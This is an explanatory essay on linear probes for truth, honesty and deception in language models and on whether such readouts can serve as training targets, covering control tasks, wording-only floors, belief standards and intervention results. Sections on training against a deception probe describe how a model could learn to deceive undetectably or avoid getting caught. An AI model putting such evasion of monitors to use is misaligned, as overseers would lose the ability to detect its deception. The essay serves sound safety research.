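# Truth, honesty and harmfulness directions in language models, and whether training can aim at them

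## What it means to aim training at a concept inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing (pretraining) and then on narrower material, with rewards for good answers, until it behaves as an assistant (post-training). During training, the network comes to encode information about what the text describes, such as which country a city is in, whether a sentence is a joke, or whether someone is asking for a recipe or for instructions to build a bomb. Researchers can recover some of this information by using a modest set of labelled examples to fit a linear function to the network's internal activity. Such a function can separate true statements from false ones, honest answers from deceptive ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones.

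Developers want honest models, but they mostly reward answers that look honest to the grader. If the network already represents honesty, and a linear function can measure that representation, they could base the reward on that measurement instead. But the function may be measuring some other property that accompanied honesty in the examples and won't accompany it elsewhere.

### Activations, directions and probes

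A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

new activation = old activation + layer's update

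The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, mostly by taking weighted sums of its entries, and adds to it. Information that an early layer writes into a fixed combination of entries therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them overwrites it. A researcher can also read that information by computing the same weighted sum.

A list of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. The simplest recipe for finding a useful one is the difference of means. Collect activations for statements known to be true and for statements known to be false, average each group, and subtract:

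w = mean(true) − mean(false)

Suppose activations had only two entries, and that the true statements average (3, 1) while the false ones average (1, 1). The direction is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). To score a new activation, multiply it entry by entry with the direction and add up the products. The average true statement scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6 and the average false one scores 2, so a natural cut-off lies halfway, at 4. A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) scores 5 and lands on the true side. Its second entry, though far from anything in the examples, makes no difference, because the direction has a zero there. (Strictly, the projection of the point onto the direction is this score divided by the direction's length, here 5 / 2 = 2.5. The division changes the scale and leaves the ranking alone.)

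A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, and the difference of means with a cut-off is one of the simplest. Logistic regression, the common alternative, searches for the weights and cut-off that best predict the labels instead of taking them from the averages. Both are linear, and the score either one gives an activation is the readout. Researchers deliberately keep probes simple because a complex classifier could compute the label from other information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about what the model had computed.

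Researchers often grade a readout by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three true statements score 6, 5 and 3, and two false ones score 4 and 2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off used to label statements true or false. Adding 10 to all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but a classifier that still uses a cut-off of 4 now labels every statement true. A probe can therefore rank a new dataset well and still misclassify much of it.

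To find out whether the model uses a direction that researchers can read, they intervene on its activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observe the output. In the toy case, adding (2, 0) to the average false statement gives (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 1), which is the average true statement. If the model then treats the false statement as true, its later layers depend on that direction or on something else the addition disturbed. If the output doesn't change, the information may be present in the activations without the model using it.

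### An argument about genomes

Part of the interest in internal targets comes from a debate, largely about biology, that began in 2022. Suppose developers want an AI system that values trees. They expect the trained network to contain a concept of a tree much like the human one, and they want to tie the system's motivation to that concept. They cannot do this before training, because the concept does not exist yet and nobody can predict which circuits will encode it, or how.

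The human genome can be compared to a model's developers. Genes lay out a brain before it has learned anything. The cortex, which probably holds most of a person's model of the world, probably starts with more or less random connections, and even the broad area that handles language varies from one person to the next. So genes cannot build a circuit that produces fear whenever a person thinks about death, because there is no predictable place to connect it. The same is true of thoughts about one's family, a swindler or a rival's rank. But genes can attach reward to signals that arrive at a predictable place. The nerve cells of the retina always develop in the same place, so genes could connect a hardwired detector for cute faces to them.

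If that is right, then the near-universal fear of death and the care most people have for their kin need another explanation. The obvious candidate is crude innate rewards combined with a lot of learning. If evolution produced a way to locate learned concepts, AI developers might copy it. Otherwise, people still ended up with fairly predictable values without one, so developers might be able to produce fairly predictable values in a network without reading its concepts.

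One could imagine a circuit that finds a concept by its position relative to other concepts. People blind from birth make this doubtful, since their cortex develops a very different layout and they still come to care about other people. I would not call that decisive evidence, and

 neither did critics in the debate: nobody knows how the anatomical layout of a brain maps onto the algorithm it runs, so concepts could keep their relations to one another while the tissue under them shifts.

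The obstacle is that the genome does not contain the location of a concept that forms only after birth. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a genome holds orders of magnitude less information than the wiring of an arbitrary brain circuit would need. A bigger genome would ease that limit but still would not supply the concept's location. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes everything a person learns as a mass of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One such pattern encodes the news that somebody finds you attractive, and it somehow has to set off an innate reaction.

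The debate produced two replies that carry over to language models. The first is that examples can pick out a concept without specifying where the brain stores it. As a deliberately unrealistic example, suppose the genome stored ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, a built-in routine could show it the pictures and find the neuron that responded most strongly. The pictures would only have to distinguish the tree concept from the brain's other learned concepts. They wouldn't have to define the boundary between trees and shrubs, because the learned concept would already include it. Defenders of the original argument objected that concepts such as death differ a good deal between cultures, and that children often have to learn from adults that death is more than a long sleep. The answer was that the differences are mostly in edge cases, since people agree that a dead lion no longer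 bites whether or not they believe in ghosts.

The second reply is that a crude innate detector can find a concept by correlation. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large thing that moves about nearby and stays there. This is nearly always a parent, so the detector is active at the same time as the chick's developing concept of its parent, and the learned concept can then guide the chick's behaviour instead. The detector has to outperform its rivals only during a short early period. In abnormal surroundings the method fails predictably, and the chick attaches itself to a human or a glider. Sceptics accept this example but deny that it settles much, because a moving shape is a sensory signal whose location in the brain is fixed from the start. It is far harder to name a crude detector that would reliably correlate with "this person is cheating me".

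Byrnes has a similar but more detailed proposal, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains for general readers. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that issues rewards and reflexes. The learning part contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which takes input from many other neurons there and learns to predict one innate signal, such as laughter or goosebumps. Connections from inputs that help the prediction persist, and the rest fade. A learned pattern, such as one representing a blunder in front of an admired colleague, can then trigger an innate reaction even though no gene describes colleagues. A Thought Assessor is very similar to a probe that uses the innate signal as its label. The theory shows how a brain could tie reward to learned concepts, but it is "far from validated in its details", as Asterisk puts it, and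 whether brains work this way remains an open question.

A researcher who fits a truth probe follows the method described in the first reply, but uses labelled statements in place of the ten pictures and searches over directions instead of single neurons. The researcher can also wait to search until pretraining is over and the concept, if there is one, has formed, which is an advantage a genome lacks.

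The examples constrain a readout only along the dimensions in which they vary, which is a weakness of this method. In the two-dimensional example, both averages had a 1 in the second entry. The direction (2, −3) gives the average true statement a score of 3 and the average false one a score of −1, a gap of 4, which is the same gap that (2, 0) gave. But the new statement at (2.5, 4) now scores 5 − 12 = −7, below the halfway mark of 1, so it is classified as false. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the examples may leave many of them unconstrained.

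Even the first entry might not represent truth. If the true statements were like "Paris is in France" and the false ones like "Paris is in Peru", it could represent how often the two names appear together in print. That frequency would be a correlate of truth, meaning a property that accompanies the intended concept in the data at hand but may not in other data.

### Feedback on outputs and feedback on internals

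Ordinary post-training does not consult the inside of the model at all. The model writes an answer, a person or another model grades it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that well-graded answers become more likely. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights is proportional to

reward(answer) × gradient of log probability(answer)

The first factor depends only on the answer. The second depends on whatever internal features made the answer likely, so training strengthens those features. Suppose a model has one feature that tracks whether a claim is true and another that tracks whether the grader will accept it. When graders judge correctly, both features favour the same answer, and a good grade strengthens both. When graders are mistaken, the features favour different answers, and training rewards the one that tracks the grader's acceptance.

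Feedback on a model's outputs can strengthen a concept the model has already learned. If the model's honesty feature drives the approved answers, rewarding those answers strengthens that feature, even if the developers don't know where it is in the network. But they can't tell from the answers whether this has happened.

Byrnes calls rewards of this type "behaviorist" in *Reward Function Design*, meaning that they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. His complaint is that a penalty for lying is then indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught, and he expects a sufficiently capable system to learn to avoid the second. (He makes the argument mainly about future systems built like brains, and extends it to language models whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.) A reward can instead include an internal readout:

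reward = grade(answer) − λ × score(activations)

Here the score comes from a deception probe, which separates honest from deceptive answers, and λ sets the score's weight. Two identical answers can earn different rewards if the activations that produced them differ.

An example from Byrnes shows the appeal of aiming training at a concept. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is somewhere in the room, since that belief has no sensory signature. If the penalty applies only to the sight, an animal can avoid it by closing its eyes. That no longer works if the machinery that issues the penalty also responds to concepts that resemble the sight of a spider. Developers would similarly like a penalty that applies whenever a model deceives, whether or not anyone could tell from its answer.

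*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, an essay from early 2026, makes a more practical argument that some goals may be much easier to specify from internals than from behaviour. One example is getting a model to do something for the right reasons, and not only because it has recognised a test. Goodfire's *Intentional Design*, in which the company argues for its own line of work, compares present training to a control system without feedback, because developers train, evaluate, adjust the set-up and train again, but cannot steer in between.

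Many developers grade answers with a reward model, a second network that ends in a linear function of its final activations. For the model in training, this is feedback on outputs, because the reward model receives the answer but has no access to the computation that produced it. The line between the two kinds of feedback is still less sharp than it may look. A comment under *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* describes a reward model as basically a probe on the last stage of the residual stream. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the activations being probed belong to the reward model.

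### Five premises

The case for internal targets rests on five claims, and each can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. A readout can recover the concept. Some simple function of the activations separates the positive cases from the negative ones, including cases that played no part in fitting it.
2. One readout serves in new cases. A probe from one dataset keeps working, unchanged, on other subjects, formats and tasks. Researchers call this transfer.
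3. The readout's content is the human concept and not a correlate. Where truth parts from plausibility, or deception from role-play, the score follows the concept the developers had in mind.
4. The model's behaviour depends on what the readout measures, so that a change there changes what the model does.
5. The link holds while training uses it. When the score becomes part of the reward, the model improves on the concept and does not merely learn to produce better scores.

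The third claim is easy to confuse with the second, but a correlate of truth can also transfer very well. If false statements sound odd in every existing dataset, a readout of oddness will pass every transfer test until someone includes false statements that sound ordinary. The fourth claim doesn't imply the third either, because steering along a direction for sounding confident may change a model's answers dramatically even if that direction has nothing to do with truth.

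The fifth differs in kind because the other four describe a network with fixed weights. A researcher can establish all four on a finished model and still learn little about what happens once the weights start to change in response to the score. If training penalizes a deception readout, the model can lower the penalty either by deceiving less or by deceiving with activations that the probe does not register.

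*In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that brains avoid the crudest form of this failure because they store beliefs and desires separately and update them by different rules. On this account, a reward triggered by a belief changes what the person wants but does not directly change the belief. Language models lack this separation. The reward adjusts the same weights that produce the activations the probe reads, so training can make the probe unreliable. Byrnes concedes that separation is only a partial defence. If a system happens on a way of deceiving that goes undetected, ordinary reinforcement will make it deceive that way more often, even if its beliefs don't change.

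## What a successful probe does and does not show

Suppose a probe sorts new statements into true and false with 97% accuracy. Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from results like this. The first is that the activations contain information about truth, so that anyone who knew them could guess the label better than chance. The second is that the model represents truth, meaning that some part of its activity stands for a statement being true and can do so even when the statement is false. The third is that the model uses this information when it produces an answer.

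A probe tests only whether information is present, and the literature has not always distinguished this from the other two claims. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, gives the usual inference that if the classifier performs well, the model has learned information relevant to the property. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a much stronger assumption behind some of this work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. One influential argument used probe accuracies across the layers of BERT, a language model from 2018, to conclude that it handles language in the same order as older software did, with surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. This conclusion about how the model works rests on what a separate classifier could read from its layers.

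A good probe does establish presence. Write Z for the label and h for the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. With equal numbers of true and false statements, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss on new statements is 0.3 bits, at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty can remain, because a better reader could only lower the figure. So the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this bound as her test for whether activations carry information about a property.

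That the activations contain information about the label is a weak claim, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they cannot contain more of this information than the sentence did, because the network computes them from the sentence. It matters more whether the network put the information into a form that a simple function can read, since a powerful enough probe may have done this itself.

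### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can do on its own. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on, from a set of 45 tags. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence. Knowing grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

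selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Since this probe could memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, its success on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real tags was 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, mostly didn't improve selectivity.

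Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe relied on it. When they probed a version of the network whose context-handling layers had never been trained, accuracy was still 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6.

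*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks are a rather trivial exercise in memory and don't resemble language, because "love" is always a noun or always a verb in a control task, whereas in English it can be either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which reads out a property by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that making the labels random does not guarantee that the activations lack the information needed to predict them. The activations encode word identity, so a method that extracts it well will also do well on the control task.

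Truth probes need a different control because researchers score them on statements the probe has not seen, and nobody can predict a random label attached to a new statement. Every probe would score at chance on that control and look selective. The random labels have to follow whatever shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt them. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed, which is more likely for states early in the chain. A probe could therefore score well by using position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which position alone cannot tell apart. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled control, by an average of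 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Wording-only floors

A probe could have high selectivity without detecting truth. If it detects only how odd a sentence sounds, it could do well on the real labels and, because it memorises nothing, fail on the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for truth.

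Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, proposes a check on one large class of such correlates. The idea is to discard the language model and see how well an ordinary classifier can predict the labels from the wording. For truth datasets the classifier receives counts of words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters. It learns from the same kind of labelled statements as the probe but has no other knowledge of the world. Its score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input would allow, and the distance between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

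(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to the true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark collected for their work on truth directions, and set the ceiling at 1. Wording alone is nearly useless on most of the datasets, with accuracy around 0.5. But it scores 0.99 and 0.97 on two datasets of number comparisons, of the form "ninety is larger than sixty" and "ninety is smaller than sixty", so a probe fitted and tested within either of them can show almost nothing about the model.

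Testing a probe on a different dataset is more revealing, because the wording patterns a classifier learns from one dataset usually don't help it on another. The figures below are accuracies for published difference-of-means probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model family.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording-only floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
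| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the probes close 94% of the gap between 0.49 and 1 ((0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49)). The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so some of this success must come from the model.

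The score of 0.00 in the bottom row means the classifier was wrong every time. Guessing would score about 0.50, so the classifier must be relying on a consistent cue. In the "larger than" sentences, a big number in first place goes with true and a big number in second place goes with false. A classifier can learn this by giving a positive weight to word pairs like "ninety is" and a negative weight to pairs like "than ninety". When it is then tested on the false sentence "ninety is smaller than sixty", it detects the big number in first place and predicts true. The cue still indicates that the first number is bigger, but that now makes the sentence false, so every confident answer is wrong.

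The 13B probe's 0.07 follows nearly the same pattern. Reversing its predictions would give 93% accuracy, so its output is informative, but it tracks "the first number is bigger" much more closely than "this sentence is true". The 70B probe, at 0.55, is close to guessing. Fitting on both kinds of comparison removes the simple cue, because a larger first number then makes the sentence true in half the data and false in the other half. Probes fitted this way reach 0.97 on translations.

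Memorisation can also make a cue predict the wrong label. The negated cities dataset repeats every city and country pair from the plain one, inserts "not", and flips the label. A classifier that has memorised "Paris" with "France" as a true pair will therefore call "Paris is not in France" true. Garg's decoder memorised some pairs this way and scored 0.35, while a linear decoder that had learned almost nothing stayed near chance at 0.47.

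Garg applied the same check to other published probes. One set predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but predictions from the wording alone reached 0.92 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 and the chat model had written the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text contained clues to those attributes by design. The chat model may still represent its user's attributes, but this data can't establish that it does.

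A probe can also fail to beat the floor because it was trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The floor here is a classifier that knows who placed each disc but not which discs later flipped, and it predicts the colour of a square with 0.80 accuracy. A linear probe on the model's activations reaches only 0.74. When the squares are relabelled "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, so the activations did encode the board state that the first probe missed.

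A probe that beats a wording-only floor may still be detecting a correlate of truth that the model learned in pretraining. Garg's classifier was not trained on web text, so it has no information about how often "Paris" and "France" appear together. A language model does, and a probe that detects this familiarity could beat the floor comfortably. The floors are also estimates, and a better classifier using the same words might raise them.

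### Harding's criteria

These controls help to establish that the model contributed something to a probe's score. They don't settle whether the model represents truth, which is a version of an older question in philosophy. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, on one strict notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were only carrying information in that sense, no model could represent something falsely.

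Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In her imagined example, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one.

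Her test for use is an intervention. Take an activation, reduce the information it carries about the property, leave the rest alone, and see whether the model gets worse at its task. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Removing it from the direction one probe happens to use may leave it legible by another route. So Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain:

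H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible and successful probe g

Here a(h) is the altered activation. If a probe gave a statement a 95% chance of being true before the change and 50% after, its uncertainty would have risen from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit. "Plausible" probes resemble what the later layers might do. For Harding this usually means small, linear probes, though she leaves the full list open. The intervention must also leave the other information in the activation intact. The same activations may carry a sentence's grammatical structure along with the number of its nouns, and if an edit damages both, the researcher cannot tell which one the model needed.

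The "larger than" probe on the 13B model shows that the activations carry information about whether a comparison is true. Even its 0.07 accuracy on "smaller than" sentences supports this, since a reversed copy of the probe would do well there. Accuracy cannot show whether the model uses that information. Testing use would require removing the information and measuring how well the model then judges number comparisons. The probe looks weakest on misrepresentation. When it labels "sixty is smaller than ninety" false, either the model has the fact wrong or the probe is reading something else. On Harding's account, an activation misrepresents only if it leads the later layers to treat the sentence as false. If the model still answers such questions correctly, the error is in the probe.

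Harding calls these criteria building blocks, which different theories will use in different ways, and doesn't offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It would also avoid tying a general account of representation to a particular task.

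### Four standards for belief

Harding wrote mainly about linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is plural. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what an internal state would need to count as something like a belief. They name four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readout is mostly right on questions the model ought to know the answer to. These questions have to be settled and unambiguous, which limits what accuracy can show, because many other properties correlate with truth on such questions. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested truth probes that two other researchers fitted to sentences without negations. When they added sentences like "penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some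 training on other negated sentences.

Coherence means that the readouts are logically consistent. A high score for "Paris is in France" should bring a low score for "Paris is not in France", a paraphrase should score the same as the original, and the readout should also work on sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" should get opposite scores, even though nobody knows which is true. Coherence alone doesn't show that a readout tracks truth, because one that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same checks.

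Uniformity requires the same way of decoding to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. If the model used one dimension for truth but reversed its sign from one subject to another, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two ways of decoding.

Use means that the model draws on the state as one would draw on a belief. In their example, the model is asked what to take out in the rain. If pushing the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar, because the effects of a belief depend on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they behave quite differently.

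By these standards the "larger than" probe does badly. Its accuracy drops when the comparison changes to "smaller than". It is also incoherent, because it would mostly give opposite labels to "ninety is larger than sixty" and "sixty is smaller than ninety", which state the same fact. This reversal violates uniformity in the way Herrmann and Levinstein describe. The probe fitted on both kinds of comparison does much better, since it also works on translations. For the use standard, Herrmann and Levinstein point to an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark altered a model's candidate truth representations while it labelled statements true or false. A systematic drop in performance would be evidence that the model relies on those representations, but only for that task, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that comprehensive tests across tasks don't yet exist.

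They see no need for a separate misrepresentation standard, because a state that represents truth can obviously assign the wrong truth value, and testing for use already involves swapping the values.

### When a detector is enough

A developer who only wants a deception probe to flag suspicious answers for a person to check may find all of this excessive. The probe then only needs low rates of missed deception and false alarms on the answers it is used to monitor, so it can rely on a correlate of deception for as long as the correlation holds. Herrmann and Levinstein leave some room for this view. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a scattered representation would be of little use to the people reading it, and they accept that trusting a system doesn't always require looking inside it. The objection seems right for a monitor under human review.

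A probe used as a training target has to meet a higher standard than one used as an alarm. Suppose developers rewarded a model for statements that the 13B "larger than" probe scores as true. The probe is wrong on 93% of "smaller than" sentences, so most of the reward for those sentences would go to falsehoods. Someone using the probe as an alarm would notice the strange results and reverse the sign, but a training run would keep rewarding the falsehoods unless the developers had built in a separate check. To be a safe training target, a probe therefore has to track truth in the same way across different kinds of statements. The model also has to rely on the information behind the score. If it doesn't, training may change the score but leave the answers much as they were.

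Even a good probe can catch a smaller share of deceptive answers once training penalises its score. Suppose a probe catches 95 of every 100 deceptive answers, and the penalty removes 90 of those 95 but none of the five it misses. Ten deceptive answers remain, and the probe catches only half of them. Its catch rate has fallen because the penalty removed only answers it could detect, even though the probe is unchanged and the model hasn't learned to hide anything.

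Herrmann and Levinstein say they hesitate to require beliefs to stay consistent as training changes a model, partly because most users only use a model whose weights are fixed. But developers who train on a readout would have to retest it against the standards as the weights change.

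## Truth directions in factual statements

Much of the research on truth directions uses short sentences that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Early results suggested that one direction in a model's activations separates the true sentences from the false ones. When researchers then inserted "not", added counting and arithmetic, or changed the wording, the direction often shifted or stopped working.

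### A search without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to recover what a model knows even when its output is false. The method uses no labels, because people can't label questions they can't answer themselves. It relies instead on the logical constraint that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

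The method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and a linear probe turns each activation into a probability that the version is true. Call these p(yes) and p(no). The search then looks for the probe with the lowest average of

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything meets this condition. The second term, the confidence loss, is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero, and is 0.25 for that probe. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The confidence loss would not be enough on its own, because a probe that outputs 0 for everything has a confidence loss of zero, though its consistency loss is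 1.

The two versions differ most obviously in their endings, "Yes" and "No", and a probe could achieve a low loss by detecting only that difference. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction is true, so in their tests they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

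Across ten datasets and five models, the probes, which were trained without labels, answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when the models were asked directly. The average excludes a sixth model because it had trained on nine of the datasets. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only one of the models built to predict the next token as current chatbots do, the probes scored 61.7%.

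Another test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, began to imitate the errors, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would expect if the model still knew the answers. But most of the other models ignored the misleading questions, so this evidence comes from one model. The loss also has no term for truth. Any property that flips between the two versions could satisfy it, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent such property left after the subtraction need not be knowledge.

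### Labelled statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell fed a model true and false statements on several topics and trained a small neural network to distinguish true from false using the model's activations. The network was highly accurate, but it was trained on statements the researchers supplied, not on lies the model had told. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier of the same design on the same statements, using Llama 3.1 8B, and got an AUROC of at least 0.96. A linear probe did about as well.

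Li, Patel and colleagues went from reading a model's activations to changing them in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They found directions with linear probes and shifted the activations along them while the model was answering, which made its answers more truthful. But the shift might have worked only on inputs like those used to find the directions.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested probes and interventions on dissimilar inputs. They built simple datasets for this, each with one topic and one template, which Garg later used for his wording-only floors. For the false city sentences, they sampled countries in proportion to how often each was the right answer, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

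Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes measure how probable a sentence is. In the plain city sentences, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigns to the sentence. In the negated ones the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". They then fitted probes to likely and unlikely continuations of non-factual text. Those probes did well on Spanish translations, where probable sentences are nearly always true, but worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth diverge. Probability therefore can't explain how well the better truth probes perform.

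To decide which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and saved its activations. They then ran it on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in the saved activations one at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The swaps mattered in three places: the city's name, the end of the sentence, and the point where the model was about to answer. They chose to probe the activations at the end of the sentence, where the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet begun to answer.

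Their mass-mean probe uses the difference of means as its direction. Logistic regression may choose a different one. Suppose the activations also encode topic, along a direction that overlaps with truth. Logistic regression tilts its own direction to avoid the interference from topic, which helps it classify but takes it away from the direction along which the model encodes truth. The difference of means doesn't tilt. To classify new statements from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark put the tilt back with a correction,

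score = w · Σ⁻¹x

where w is the difference of means, x is the activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary among statements with the same label.

The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, already described for difference-of-means probes, also held for the other types of probe they tried.

### Changing the verdict

For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark gave the model Spanish translations to label TRUE or FALSE, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false one. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own score, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect is

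(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the change does nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

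| Direction fitted on | Logistic regression, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two kinds of probe classify the translations about equally well, so the gap between the first two columns shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. A direction taken from statements about city locations even changes whether the model judges statements about Spanish vocabulary to be true or false.

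Two rows are harder to explain. On the 13B model, adding "smaller than" sentences makes the probe more accurate on translations but cuts its effect from 0.71 to 0.26. And the direction for likely text, a poor truth classifier, moves the verdict almost as much as the direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability are so closely correlated in the translations, but they leave the question open. The experiment shows that the model's labels depend on something that lies partly along these directions, but it doesn't show that this something is truth. Marks and Tegmark say their uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

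### What "not" does to the geometry

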